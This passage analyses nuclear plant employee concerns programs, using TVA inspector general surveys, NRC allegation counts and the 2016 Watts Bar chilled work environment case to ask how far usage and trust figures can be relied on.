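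The only question the board left for a hearing was whether TVA had fired Wetzel for protected activity. It thought the NRC staff had produced "scant evidence" so far, but the facts were in dispute, including what Shea had told the review board. The staff withdrew the case before the hearing, and the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Order (Granting Joint Motion for Termination)* (2021) closed it without deciding that question.

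A company can avoid much of this trouble without a change in the law. It can have an outsider investigate both complaints and begin each interview by saying whose conduct is in question. It can also promise not to punish people for what they honestly say in interviews. Without that promise, the technician with the doubtful valve test would be wise to say as little as possible to any investigator, including one from the ECP.

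## Counting how much the program is used

Cases in an employee concerns program are easy to count, but the count leaves out concerns that employees never report. This is the main difficulty with judging a program by how much people use it. A technician who doesn't trust the investigators, for example, may never report a doubtful valve test. A well-run plant can therefore have the same number of cases as one where employees are afraid to report concerns.

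### Five measures and who publishes them

| Measure | How to work it out | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of use | New cases in a year for every 100 workers, including contractors | Rarely; TVA's can be estimated for 2004–06 |
| Ever used | Share of surveyed workers who say they have used the program | Rarely; TVA's is public for 1996–2006 |
| Anonymous share | Anonymous cases as a share of all cases | Not usually |
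| Substantiated share | Cases in which the investigator confirmed at least one concern, as a share of closed cases | Not usually for ECPs; the NRC publishes figures for allegations |
| Cases per allegation | ECP cases divided by allegations to the NRC from the same site and period | Only the allegations |

A company has to decide what counts as a case. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*, a typical allegation contains one to three separate concerns. The same is probably true of visits to an ECP, so a company that counts concerns will report more cases than one that counts visits, even if employees use both programs equally.

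The NRC posts six sets of allegation counts for each site and updates them monthly. They cover all allegations from outside the agency, allegations from on-site sources, complaints of discrimination (the NRC's term for retaliation), open cases, substantiated cases, and substantiated cases that led to a regulatory response. "On-site sources" are current and former employees of the licensee and its contractors, plus anonymous callers, who the NRC assumes work at the site.

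Operators discuss trends in their ECPs with NRC staff but don't normally publish the numbers. One good reason is that an employer with few workers could use the numbers to guess who had complained. The NRC withholds allegation counts for vendors and most small licensees for this reason. A site with three ECP cases a year has the same problem, but a company with ten sites could publish a combined total without exposing anyone.

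### What TVA's numbers show

The 248 closed files in a 2006 review by TVA's inspector general covered 23 months. In May 2006, 7,294 employees and contractors had access to TVA's nuclear plants. That is roughly 3.4 cases for every 100 workers over the whole period, or about 1.8 a year.

The true rate could be somewhat different because the reviewers counted cases by when they closed, not when they began. The workforce had also been growing because TVA was restarting a reactor at Browns Ferry. If the average workforce over the 23 months was smaller than in May 2006, the rate was higher than 1.8.

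In its first year, Detroit Edison's SAFETEAM heard concerns from a fifth of the workers, about eleven times TVA's rate. But SAFETEAM was interviewing people at a construction site, while TVA's staff mostly waited for workers to come to them. A company can greatly increase its count just by interviewing more people.

TVA OIG also asked workers whether they had ever used the programs:

| Share who had ever used the program | 1996 | 1998 | 2000 | 2002 | 2004 | 2006 |
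|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVA employees, TVA's program | 17% | 9% | 11% | 13% | 12% | 10.5% |
| Contractors, TVA's program | 13% | 9% | 4% | 9% | 8% | 11.3% |
| Contractors, their employer's program | 12% | 7% | 11% | 6% | 9% | 8.4% |

Each survey covered about 200 TVA employees, so the fall from 17% to 9% is probably real, but the later changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. The contractor samples were smaller, with 53 to 154 people. The results for employees fit the estimated rate of use fairly well. At 1.8 cases per 100 workers a year, it would take about six years for 10.5% of a stable workforce to use the program, if nobody used it twice.

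The share of employees who say they have ever used the program is a poor guide to recent changes in use. Someone who used it once in 1986 would still answer yes in 2006. The share can also fall because long-serving employees leave, even if the remaining workers use the program as much as before. That may have happened at TVA, which was cutting its nuclear workforce in the late 1990s.

Allegations to the NRC fell over the same period. The site tables in the NRC's *Status of Allegation Program Fiscal Year 1999 Annual Report* give these figures for on-site sources at TVA's plants, in fiscal years that run from October to September:

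| Plant | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry | 5 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Sequoyah | 20 | 19 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Watts Bar | 46 | 28 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 71 | 57 | 38 | 17 | 16 |

The total fell by 55 allegations, and Watts Bar accounted for 40 of those. TVA OIG's chart, which uses calendar years and isn't limited to on-site sources, has higher numbers but a similar pattern. Allegations fell from a peak of 98 a year in the mid-1990s to a low of 10, then rose for three years up to 2006. TVA OIG reported that people attributed much of the fall to job cuts, and it thought the Browns Ferry restart might explain the rise.

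In 2004–06, the NRC recorded no more than 38 allegations a year about TVA, while TVA's internal programs closed about 129 cases a year. TVA's workers therefore took at least three cases to a company program for each one they took to the regulator. It's hard to tell whether that ratio is good, because no other operator has published one.

### What a high or low count can mean

Use of an ECP can be low because supervisors fix problems quickly, or because employees have never heard of the program or think that it will expose them or achieve nothing. In June 2024, NRC inspectors interviewed 12 people from four departments at the St. Lucie plant in Florida. They felt free to raise safety concerns, but most were hesitant to take one to the ECP. At a plant like that, low use of the ECP is very little help in judging how many problems there are.

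A high count is just as ambiguous, because workers may trust the program or may have given up on their supervisors. Events at the site can also raise the count. At the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan, on-site allegations to the NRC rose from 3 in fiscal 1997 to 15 in fiscal 1999. The NRC had seen the same pattern at other plants during long shutdowns and didn't conclude that Cook's workers were afraid to speak up.

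The NRC's 2005 guidance suggests that the share of anonymous concerns may indicate whether people fear retaliation. But the share could also rise because the company has opened an online hotline that makes anonymous reporting easier. The guidance also recommends tracking how many cases are waiting and how old they are. These measures are less ambiguous, because a growing number of old cases means the program isn't keeping up, whatever people's reasons for using it.

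A low substantiated share may mean that workers are passing on rumours or that investigators aren't looking hard enough. The share can also depend on the type of concern. From 2020 to 2024, the NRC substantiated an average of about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of concerns about other users of nuclear material. Many concerns in the second group were about radioactive products for sale online, and these are probably easier to confirm than a claim about a manager's motives, so the lower figure for reactors doesn't necessarily mean that reactor workers are less reliable.

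### Reading the two channels together

Comparing ECP cases with NRC allegations removes some of the ambiguity. If both fall, the plant may have fewer problems. If allegations rise while ECP use falls, workers still have concerns but may be taking them to the NRC instead.

| | NRC allegations low or falling | NRC allegations high or rising |
|---|---|---|
| **ECP use steady or rising** | Workers probably accept the internal route, unless the company is simply asking more people | The site may have a real problem, but some workers still trust the ECP |
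| **ECP use low or falling** | Either there are few problems or people are keeping quiet | Workers may be bypassing the company, which is the clearest warning sign |

The NRC included this warning sign in its abandoned 1997 proposal, and its 2005 guidance recommends a similar comparison of allegations with all concerns workers raise internally. The guidance suggests comparing retaliation complaints separately, since an ECP may handle concerns about faulty valves well but not complaints about managers.

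The numbers at one site are usually small, which makes trends unreliable. In 2024, the median operating site had three on-site allegations. If a site averages three a year and they arrive independently, chance alone will produce six or more in about one year out of twelve. The NRC therefore reviews only sites with much larger numbers. In 2024, it reviewed one-reactor sites with more than 2.25 times the median number of allegations, two-reactor sites with more than 3 times, and three-reactor sites with more than 4.5 times.

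Two sites exceeded their limits, and the NRC reached different conclusions about them. At St. Lucie, on-site allegations rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024. The plant's ECP and the NRC both received more concerns from the operations department, which runs the reactors. The ECP received no discrimination concerns, but the NRC received six, three times as many as the year before. The NRC closed all six without substantiating them, although a third of the people who raised them had chosen not to pursue them. An NRC team interviewed about 75 people in operations and found that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled work environment. Most operators wouldn't take a nuclear safety concern up their chain of command.

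At Quad Cities in Illinois, allegations rose from 3 to 11. The ECP also received more nuclear safety concerns to investigate, and both the ECP and the NRC noticed a trend in the health physics (radiation protection) department. Inspectors spoke to 179 people and judged the work environment adequate. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* lists none of the site's 2024 allegations as substantiated as of May 2026.

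The total number of allegations would have flagged both sites. The lack of discrimination concerns brought to the ECP at St. Lucie was more informative, because it suggested that people with such complaints were avoiding the program. But it took interviews to establish how bad the problem was.

Comparing the number of concerns with the number of reports in the corrective action program is sometimes useful. St. Lucie had 31 on-site allegations in fiscal 1999, more than any other reactor site. About half of the concerns that the NRC received about the plant in mid-1999 involved security, and inspectors noticed that the security department had found and fixed more problems than it had reported internally. The company then discovered that several other departments also rarely used the corrective action program. After managers pressed them to use it, the number of reports rose markedly.

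### Did better programs cause the fall in the late 1990s?

In fiscal 1999, the NRC received 41% fewer allegations than in fiscal 1997. The agency's staff believed this was mainly because reactor operators had improved their ECPs and the way line managers dealt with concerns. If they were right, the drop would be some of the best evidence that ECPs work.

The staff based this view on "anecdotal information" from conversations with people who had made allegations, ECP managers and other company managers. The managers had an obvious interest in crediting their own improvements. The staff also thought that the NRC's orders to Millstone and South Texas had encouraged the whole industry to improve. Yet South Texas had 13 on-site allegations in both years.

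One alternative explanation is that a few troubled sites calmed down. The NRC's site tables make it possible to check this for the 55 sites with figures for all five years:

| On-site allegations | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | Change, 1997–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five busiest sites in 1997 | 85 | 148 | 173 | 95 | 77 | −55% |
| Other 50 sites | 319 | 373 | 397 | 328 | 231 | −42% |
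| All 55 sites | 404 | 521 | 570 | 423 | 308 | −46% |

The five busiest sites (St. Lucie, Millstone, San Onofre, Clinton and Salem/Hope Creek) account for a little over a third of the fall, but allegations at the other sites still fell by 42%. Of the 55 sites, 35 had fewer allegations in 1999 than in 1997, ten had more and ten had the same number, so something was affecting most of the industry.

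The table also shows that 1997 was the peak. Measured from 1995, the fall is only 24%. Some of the drop after 1997 may have been a return to normal after two unusually busy years.

A smaller workforce could also have reduced allegations across many sites. TVA OIG reported this explanation for much of the decline at TVA, but the NRC didn't adjust its national figures for the number of workers. Job cuts can also increase the figures. At Millstone, retaliation complaints rose from 7 to 11 in fiscal 1999 while the company was shrinking its workforce.

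Workers might also have lost faith in the NRC, though the agency's surveys of people who had made allegations show no sign of a collapse in confidence. *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Allegation Program from Review of Survey Forms* (Travers, 1999) reports that in December 1995, 42% of the 45 people who replied were critical of how the NRC had handled their allegations. Two years later, 39% of 44 were. Only about 30% of the people surveyed replied each time, and the surveys left out anyone who had never contacted the agency. Between the two surveys, the NRC cut the average time to close a technical allegation from 248 days to 145.

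Two other findings count against the staff's explanation. Between fiscal 1998 and 1999, allegations about reactor operators fell by 29%, but the number alleging discrimination stayed the same. If workplaces had improved as much as the staff believed, retaliation complaints should probably have fallen too, unless layoffs were producing new ones. And if better ECPs were receiving concerns that would otherwise have gone to the NRC, more workers should have been using them. At TVA, the share of employees who had ever used the program was 9% in 1998 and 11% in 2000, a difference well within the survey's margin of error.

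TVA's experience fits better with the other half of the staff's claim, that line managers had improved, since workers who get a good answer from a supervisor need neither the ECP nor the NRC. It also fits with job cuts. The NRC started posting allegation counts online during fiscal 1999, and the staff reported that companies responded by surveying workers and changing their ECPs. That may have helped later, but about half of the fall came before the end of fiscal 1998.

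Better programs may well have contributed, but the NRC's figures can't show how much. Testing the claim properly would require the number of ECP cases and workers at each site for the same years.

### The latest figures

Allegations to the NRC began to fall in 2015 and to rise again in 2021, though they remain far below the levels of the 1990s. The NRC received 268 in 2023 and 261 in 2024, counting reactors, other nuclear sites and their suppliers.

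On-site allegations about operating reactors fell from 159 in 2024 to 133 in 2025, according to the site counts in the NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received*. St. Lucie dropped from 20 to 2 and Quad Cities from 11 to 3. These two drops equal the entire net fall of 26, so the total for the other sites didn't change. The NRC's June 2026 update adds 66 allegations for the first half of that year, almost exactly the 2025 pace. TVA's three plants had 16 in 2024, 11 in 2025 and one in the first half of 2026.

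Palisades in Michigan stands out in the recent figures, with 8 on-site allegations in 2025 and 6 in the first half of 2026. It has one reactor, so its 2025 total would have exceeded the limit the NRC used for 2024.

No reactor operator appears to have published a recent ECP count to compare with these numbers. The NRC's account of Quad Cities comes closest, but it reports only that nuclear safety concerns at the site's ECP increased, without giving figures.

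## Finding out whether workers trust the program

A site with few ECP cases may be well run, or its workers may be afraid to speak up, so it makes sense to ask them what they would do with a safety concern. TVA's inspector general did this every two years from 1996 to 2006, using mostly the same questions. This seems to be the longest public record of such surveys for any operator.

### TVA's surveys from 1996 to 2006

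For the last of these surveys, TVA OIG took a random sample of the people with access to TVA's nuclear plants in May 2006. Its staff interviewed 181 TVA employees and 154 contractors at the three plants and the nuclear offices in Chattanooga. They also asked everyone to fill in an anonymous feedback form, where people could mention anything they hadn't wanted to say aloud. The earlier surveys sampled about as many employees but fewer contractors.

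TVA's own employees gave these answers:

| Share of TVA employees who | 1996 | 1998 | 2000 | 2002 | 2004 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| would take a nuclear safety or quality problem to the program | 93% | 94% | 94% | 91% | 93% | 88.9% |
| would take it to their supervisor first | 92% | 92% | 92% | 93% | 94% | 90.6% |
| felt free to express an unpopular view without hurting their career | 78% | 86% | 85% | 88% | 87% | 81.2% |
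| believed the corrective action program was effective | not asked | 91% | 81% | 80% | 69% | 60.2% |
| thought their site resolved problems well or very well | 75% | 73% | 76% | 71% | 71% | 59% |

The interviewers asked the first question only of people who knew the program existed, but in every survey at least 96% of employees knew about it.

The 2006 figures for the program and the supervisor can include the same people, because an employee could plan to tell the supervisor first and go to the program if that failed. Many employees seem to have seen the program this way. When TVA OIG asked what the program was mainly for, 46% called it an alternative or additional path to line management, and only about 10% called it a safe place to register a concern.

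### Which changes are too large to be chance

A sample of 181 people gives only an estimate of what all the employees would say. If a share *p* of *n* people give an answer, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin of error for the 88.9% who would use the program is 4.6 percentage points, so the true figure was probably between 84% and 94%. The margin for a change between two surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. A change smaller than that could easily be chance.

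| Change | Fall, in points | Margin, in points | Larger than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who would use the program, 1998–2006 | 5.1 | 5.5 | No |
| Employees who would go to their supervisor first, 2004–06 | 3.4 | 5.5 | No |
| Employees who felt free to express an unpopular view, 2004–06 | 5.8 | 7.6 | No |
| Employees who believed in the corrective action program, 1998–2006 | 30.8 | 8.0 | Yes |
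| Employees who believed in the corrective action program, 2004–06 | 8.8 | 9.9 | No |
| Employees who thought their site resolved problems well, 2004–06 | 12 | 9.9 | Yes |
| Contractors who would use TVA's program, 2004–06 | 16.1 | about 8 | Yes |

TVA OIG wrote that confidence in the corrective action program had "declined significantly" since 2004. Among employees alone, the two-year fall is slightly too small to rule out chance. But contractors' confidence fell by almost the same amount, from 68% to 59.1%, and the combined fall for both groups is 9 points, with a margin of error of about 8. Confidence has clearly fallen since 1998.

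The contractors in the last row worked for companies that had their own concerns programs, and 89.6% of contractors in 2006 would still have used their main program. They may have preferred it to TVA's. The restart at Browns Ferry had also brought in new people, who may not have known TVA's staff.

Employees' willingness to use the ECP therefore held fairly steady while their faith in the ordinary system for fixing problems fell sharply. They may have seen the two as separate and still trusted the ECP, although it depends on line managers to correct most of what it finds, so people who doubted that their site fixed problems had some reason to doubt the ECP too. Alternatively, nearly everyone may say yes when asked whether they would report a safety problem, whatever they think of the people who would receive the report.

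### Few complaints, but few opinions

TVA OIG also asked whether the program was effective, which is closer to a question about trust. From 1996 to 2004, only 2% to 6% of employees called it ineffective. The rest split almost evenly between those who called it effective and those who had no opinion or no basis for one, with each group making up 42% to 56% of employees. In 2004, 93% said they would take a nuclear safety problem to the program, which means many of them must have been willing to use it without having an opinion on whether it was effective.

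The 2006 chart is unreliable on what happened next, because it counts 251 responses from 181 people. The question about the program's purpose also received 251 answers, so somebody may have copied the wrong total. The charts for 2000 and 2002 have the same fault, though their results are close to those for the other years.

### Why the answers probably flatter the program

In 2006, 99.4% of employees said they would report a nuclear safety problem. The questions about reporting were hypothetical, though, and a federal investigator was asking them, so a technician who said no would have been admitting to neglecting their job. But the Tennessee Valley Authority's Office of the Inspector General was separate from plant management, so people probably spoke more freely than they would have to a manager.

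Most of the answers also came from people who had never used the program, since only 10.5% of employees (about 19 of the 181) had. Even if all 19 had said they wouldn't use it again, up to 89.5% of employees could still have said they would use it, slightly more than the actual result. TVA OIG didn't publish the users' answers separately, and 19 people would have been too few for a reliable figure.

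The sample also excluded people who had already left, including those who resigned or lost their jobs after raising a concern. TVA OIG didn't report how many people refused an interview.

An average can also hide a department where many workers distrust the program. If 11% of employees wouldn't use it, they might be scattered across three plants or might all work for the same few supervisors. The second possibility is much more dangerous, because a supervisor who frightens one member of a crew has probably frightened the others, so nobody may be willing to report a problem with a valve test. If the employees are scattered, a coworker may still report it.

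Employees were about as willing to take complaints of intimidation and harassment to the program. In 2006, 89.5% said they felt free to do so. TVA OIG gave reasons for 16 who didn't say yes. Five feared reprisal, two thought the program wouldn't deal with the problem effectively, two would have handled it themselves, one would have reported it elsewhere, and six had reasons that weren't negative. These numbers are small, but fear of reprisal was a more common reason than doubt that the program would be effective.

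### The comments of 1993

The comments that the NRC's review team collected in 1993 were much more negative. People suspected that ECPs existed to identify complainers, and they described workplaces that promoted the employees least likely to "make waves", pressured colleagues who raised concerns, or used priority systems to delay dealing with problems.

These comments and TVA's surveys have opposite weaknesses. TVA OIG chose people at random, but few of them had used the program. The commenters knew far more about what happens after somebody complains, since many had been through a dispute. But they chose to comment, and a worker whose concern the company had fixed in a week had little reason to write. The comments can show how a program can fail a worker, but not how often it does, and averaging them with the surveys wouldn't help.

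The review team called the extent of harassment in the industry "unknown and difficult to measure" and recommended that the NRC develop its own survey, partly to find out how large the problem was.

### Operators at Sequoyah and Browns Ferry

Ten years after its last survey in the series, TVA's inspector general asked workers about the company's program and the NRC in the same interviews. The NRC had sent a letter about the chilled work environment at Watts Bar, and the inspector general wanted to know whether operators elsewhere were also afraid to raise concerns. TVA OIG's *Work Environment for Operators at Sequoyah Nuclear Plant* (2016) covers interviews with 123 people in the operations department, including nine managers. TVA OIG's *Work Environment for Operators at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (2016) covers interviews with 109 people, a random half of the department's employees and its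 managers.

| Comfortable reporting a nuclear safety or quality concern to | Sequoyah | Browns Ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Their supervisor | 99% | 100% |
| Site management | 98% | 99% |
| ECP staff | 88% | 95% |
| The NRC | 97% | 98% |

The ECP came last at both plants. At Sequoyah, about 11 more people were comfortable with the NRC than with the ECP, a difference too large to be due to chance. At Browns Ferry, the difference was only about three people.

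Some workers avoided the ECP for reasons other than distrust. At Sequoyah, some operators thought it was ineffective, but others had rarely dealt with its staff or thought it was the wrong place for a nuclear safety concern. At Browns Ferry, people said they would use their chain of command first. Some also pointed out that the program's anonymity wouldn't give them whistleblower protection. That objection is reasonable, because a worker claiming retaliation has to prove that the employer knew about the report.

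TVA OIG recommended that the company make the program's role better known at both plants. In 2006, 98.3% of employees had known that the program existed, but workers can know that without knowing how it handles concerns.

The interviews also show that willingness to report can be a poor measure of trust. At Browns Ferry, 99% of interviewees were comfortable taking a safety concern to site management, but only 72% trusted middle managers and 42% trusted upper management, which included the site vice-president. Sixteen per cent said management had ignored a concern they raised.

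At Sequoyah, all but one person felt free to report a nuclear safety concern without fear of retaliation. But 17% had experienced some form of retaliation or knew of someone who had, and 24% said management had overridden one of their concerns. Several complained of "operator shopping", in which managers who were refused by one operator asked others until someone agreed. In one example, when operators asked for a ladder or scaffolding, managers found a colleague who would do the job without it.

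### Davis-Besse and the years since

Workers don't always give reassuring answers when surveyed. In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered serious damage to the head of the reactor vessel. The NRC kept the plant shut until spring 2004, and toward the end it did so because the company hadn't made enough progress in restoring its safety culture. The owner hired an outside firm to survey the workforce. According to *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015), 70% of workers felt free to raise concerns with management, 67% believed that managers wanted to hear about them, and 21% disagreed that management refused to tolerate retaliation.

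Lochbaum, a long-standing critic of the NRC, was summarising somebody else's survey and didn't report a figure for the plant's ECP. But results this far below TVA's are evidence that workers will admit to fear if the fear is widespread enough, or if they trust the people asking. This counts somewhat against the idea that everyone says yes automatically.

Lochbaum mainly criticised the NRC itself. He compared Davis-Besse with surveys of the agency's staff, the latest of which, in 2012, had 2,981 responses. About 69% of the NRC's employees were willing to use its formal procedures for disagreeing with a decision, and 61% thought people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. He was astonished that the NRC had made plant owners fix similar problems while doing little about its own. The figures also show that it can be hard to get staff to trust a channel for dissent,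 even at an organisation that inspects such channels elsewhere.

No public survey from 2020 or later appears to give figures on trust in an ECP. The closest recent evidence is from NRC interviews at Sequoyah in 2019 and St. Lucie in 2024, but the Sequoyah interviews concerned a program that hadn't started yet, and the St. Lucie interviews involved only 12 people.

### How NRC inspectors test trust

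NRC inspectors ask about trust during a team inspection of each reactor site every two years. Under the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2024), they first review the company's survey results, allegations to the NRC and the ECP's records to decide how many people to interview and where. They then talk mainly to non-supervisory workers with varying experience from several departments and, where possible, to contractors who have worked there for at least six months.

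The suggested questions include "How do you feel about using ECP? Are you confident about confidentiality?" Another is whether the worker feels free to go to the NRC without fear of retaliation. Inspectors can ask these questions one to one or in a focus group of about eight to ten or more people. Everyone in a group must be at the same supervisory level, so nobody has to answer in front of their boss.

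If evidence suggests a problem, a senior NRC official in the region can order a closer look. The NRC's *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021) recommends talking to randomly chosen workers in groups of 8 to 12, with each group drawn from a single work group, and reaching 10–20% of each work group in total. Inspectors ask how confident people are that the employee concerns program (ECP) will deal with a concern properly and protect their identity, and why. They also interview the ECP manager and check whether what people say matches the program's files.

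The most thorough method is for plants whose poor performance has already led to a major inspection. Under NRC guidance revised in April 2025, the interviewer asks "Where would you go to raise a safety issue?" without suggesting any answers. This is a better test than TVA OIG's questions because a worker who has forgotten about the ECP or has a low opinion of it won't mention it. The interviewer then asks why the worker chose that route and whether any experience influenced the choice.

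Next, the interviewer goes through the supervisor, the corrective action program, the ECP, the NRC and any other route, asking the same things about each:

- Have you ever used it, and if not, why not?
- Did it deal with your issue adequately?
- If it didn't, did you take the issue further?
- Did you get timely feedback?
- Do you know of anybody else who got an unacceptable response?

The interviewer can also ask workers whether the ECP office is easy to reach or too visible, and whether they know of any breach of confidentiality. The interviewer can ask managers whether they think the program is independent enough.

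At least two assessors collect information separately from each part of the site. They aim to interview about 20% of the people in the work groups closest to the plant's problems and 10% elsewhere. They can't rely on one person's account unless other evidence supports it. This rule protects a company from someone with a grudge, but it could lead the NRC to discount the only person who knows that the ECP leaked a name.

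Focus groups may be a poor way to find out whether workers trust the ECP. NRC guidance advises against using them for sensitive subjects or when participants worry about confidentiality, and warns that a few people can dominate a group or push it towards agreement. A technician who doesn't trust the ECP to keep concerns confidential is unlikely to say so in front of nine colleagues. The groups are also small. If one worker in ten distrusts the program, about a third of randomly chosen groups of ten will include no one who does.

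The standard in the routine inspection is also fairly low. One of the NRC's criteria is that employees appear willing to raise nuclear safety concerns through at least one route. A plant where workers are willing to talk to their supervisors can meet this criterion even if none of them would use the ECP. The criterion is reasonable for judging the plant as a whole, but a good inspection report isn't evidence that workers trust the program.

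In these assessments, NRC inspectors judge the company's surveys and don't run their own, despite the 1994 recommendation. They check whether the company tested the questions beforehand, surveyed a representative sample, kept managers out of the room and explained who would see the answers. They also check whether anybody tested if differences between groups could be due to chance. TVA OIG's surveys would do well on sampling, but its 2006 report calls the fall in confidence significant without including such a test.

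### The program or the regulator

No published survey appears to have had nuclear workers choose between an ECP and the NRC, or rank them. The 2016 interviews come closest, but operators could say they were comfortable with both. TVA OIG's earlier surveys may have come close too. In 2006, 93.9% of employees included their supervisor among their top three choices for reporting a problem, but TVA OIG didn't publish what the other choices were.

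According to the available figures, operators at Sequoyah in 2016 were more comfortable with the NRC than with the company's program, and operators at Browns Ferry were about equally comfortable with both. Other workers may feel differently, because some operators hold personal NRC licences and deal with its staff regularly, while a welder on a six-week contract may never have met an inspector.

Workers' actions look different from what they say. In 2004–06, TVA's workers took at least three cases to an internal program for each one they took to the NRC. But the internal programs had staff at each plant and could accept personnel complaints that the NRC wouldn't handle. A worker may also go to the company first because it can fix a problem sooner, yet trust the NRC more if the company does nothing. The figures on what workers do and what they say could therefore both be right.

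Comparing the views of people who have used each channel would be more informative, but no operator seems to have published survey results from people who used its ECP. In the NRC's surveys of people who had brought it allegations in the 1990s, about 40% of those who replied were critical. In October 2000, the NRC began a one-year pilot in which it sent a one-page questionnaire with the letter explaining the outcome of each case. Without similar results for ECPs, nobody can tell whether 40% is bad or normal for people with a serious complaint.

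A company could answer the question fairly cheaply. Browns Ferry had about 1,400 full-time employees in 2016, few enough to survey all of them and avoid sampling error. An outside firm could describe two situations, a doubtful valve test and a manager who has punished someone for reporting such a test, and ask workers anonymously where they would go first and second in each. It could then report the answers by department, and separately for people who had used the ECP or gone to the NRC, as long as the groups were large enough to protect their identities. The second situation matters more, because a worker who thinks a manager is the problem most needs a channel outside line management.

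## Recognising a failed program: Watts Bar

Between December 2015 and early January 2016, the NRC, TVA's inspector general and TVA's own ECP received complaints about the operations department at Watts Bar. The complaint that reached the inspector general on 4 January alleged a chilled and hostile working environment. TVA was finishing the plant's second reactor at the time. People who attended a meeting about the 2015 refuelling shutdown said a senior manager had told about 100 people that anyone who didn't believe in a 30-day shutdown should leave, and an executive had said, "Operators will no longer be able to use their pocket veto." Their accounts appear in TVA Office of the Inspector General's *NTD Consulting Group, LLC's Assessment of Tennessee Valley Authority's Evaluation* (2017), a report the inspector general commissioned from a nuclear consulting firm.

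On 11 January, managers took a senior reactor operator off shift shortly after the operator raised a safety concern. They cited a performance problem from more than three weeks earlier. TVA's internal reviews found no retaliation, but an outside investigator hired by the ECP thought it was a clear case of retaliation, and the consultants later agreed.

### The NRC's letter and TVA's reply

On 23 March 2016, the NRC's regional administrator, Catherine Haney, sent TVA a letter titled *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns*. It concluded that operators didn't feel free to raise safety concerns because they feared retaliation and thought managers weren't addressing the concerns they raised. It also cited evidence that people outside the control room had put undue pressure on licensed operators. The NRC had found no serious safety violations, but it thought the employee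 concerns program and the corrective action program had given managers chances to notice the problem, and that managers hadn't fully acted on the information.

The NRC wanted a plan within 30 days. Among other things, TVA had to explain how independent people would assess the problem, whether it extended beyond operations, and how well the ECP had worked in the past.

TVA's *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016), submitted on 22 April, listed 51 actions, 25 of them already complete. TVA had put a new vice-president in charge of the site and told staff that the control room had the final say over plant operations. None of the review team's six key members came from Watts Bar's senior leadership or operations department, but five worked for TVA. The sixth was a retired NRC regional administrator.

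A separate TVA team finished a root cause analysis on 3 May. The team attributed the problem partly to poor communication about new performance and discipline policies, and found no evidence of a chilled work environment outside operations.

### How five safeguards missed the problem

The inspector general hired NTD Consulting Group to judge TVA's response and review the history of its safety culture. The consultants read records of more than 400 interviews by the inspector general's staff, along with surveys, internal analyses and NRC documents, but conducted no interviews themselves. They first briefed TVA in July 2016, and the inspector general published their final report in April 2017.

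They concluded that both of TVA's main analyses were inadequate and that the 51 actions probably wouldn't have a lasting effect. The actions mostly changed procedures and communications, but the consultants thought the main causes were distrust of management and intimidating behaviour by some senior managers. They also found that the ECP and four other safeguards had failed to recognise the early signs:

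- The **ECP** had survey results showing fear of retaliation, and it knew how many allegations were going to the NRC.
- The **corrective action program** recorded earlier safety culture problems, but the resulting fixes changed procedures more than managers' behaviour.
- **Quality assurance** noticed a possible early sign but dismissed it as an isolated case.
- The **Nuclear Safety Culture Monitoring Panel**, an internal group that was supposed to spot such problems, showed no awareness of them in its August or November 2015 minutes. Its chair later sponsored TVA's root cause analysis.
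- The **Nuclear Safety Review Board**, which oversees plant safety, noticed in late 2015 that the operations department's performance was declining. But it praised the ECP as "proactive" and attributed the high number of concerns to construction.

These safeguards were not fully independent of one another. The panel and the review board both used information from the ECP and the corrective action program, so a weakness in either program could mislead them too. In 2012, the review board's members interviewed plant staff about safety culture themselves, but the consultants found no sign of such interviews in the board's 2015 minutes.

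### How the ECP changed an outside investigation

In February 2016, the ECP brought in two outside investigators to look into the complaint it had received. They interviewed 45 randomly selected operations staff who worked on shift. All 45 said they would raise a safety concern, but 33% weren't confident that they could do so without fear of retaliation, and 49% weren't confident about raising concerns of any kind. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their trust in their unit supervisors at 4.9 and in the site vice-president at 1.91.

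Senior managers at the site rejected the findings. One investigator told the inspector general's staff that the managers disliked hearing that they had contributed to the problem, and that nobody invited him to the next briefing. TVA's root cause analysis then left out these interviews and discussed only the second phase, which gave a much less damaging picture.

The ECP had also edited the report by the outside investigators TVA had hired, so the report was not independent even though the investigation was. ECP staff removed the term "chilled work environment", allowing "chill" and "chilled" only in quotations from the person who had complained. They wrote the six-page executive summary themselves, using "degraded work environment" instead.

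### "Chilled" or "degraded"

The NRC's definition of a chilled work environment doesn't require proof that anyone has suffered retaliation. TVA's root cause analysis used the term "degraded work environment" 28 times, but the consultants couldn't find it in NRC rules or industry guidance. When the inspector general's staff asked members of the team that wrote the analysis what the term meant, they got eight different definitions.

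According to the consultants, TVA's lawyers had told managers not to use the word "chilled". The inspector general blacked out the details in the public version because legal privilege might cover them. The consultants thought the lawyers' instruction meant the ECP could conclude that a department did not have a chilled work environment, but not that it did. Lochbaum (2017) wrote in *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* that TVA couldn't find chilled environments outside operations but found degraded ones "almost every place they look".

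The ECP's own survey for the root cause analysis had found serious problems elsewhere. Only 67% of respondents in engineering, 55% in maintenance, 50% in chemistry and 34% in security believed they could raise any concern without fear of harassment or retaliation. Twelve of 15 first-line supervisors didn't see the ECP as a place to take concerns, and 11 of those 12 preferred the inspector general.

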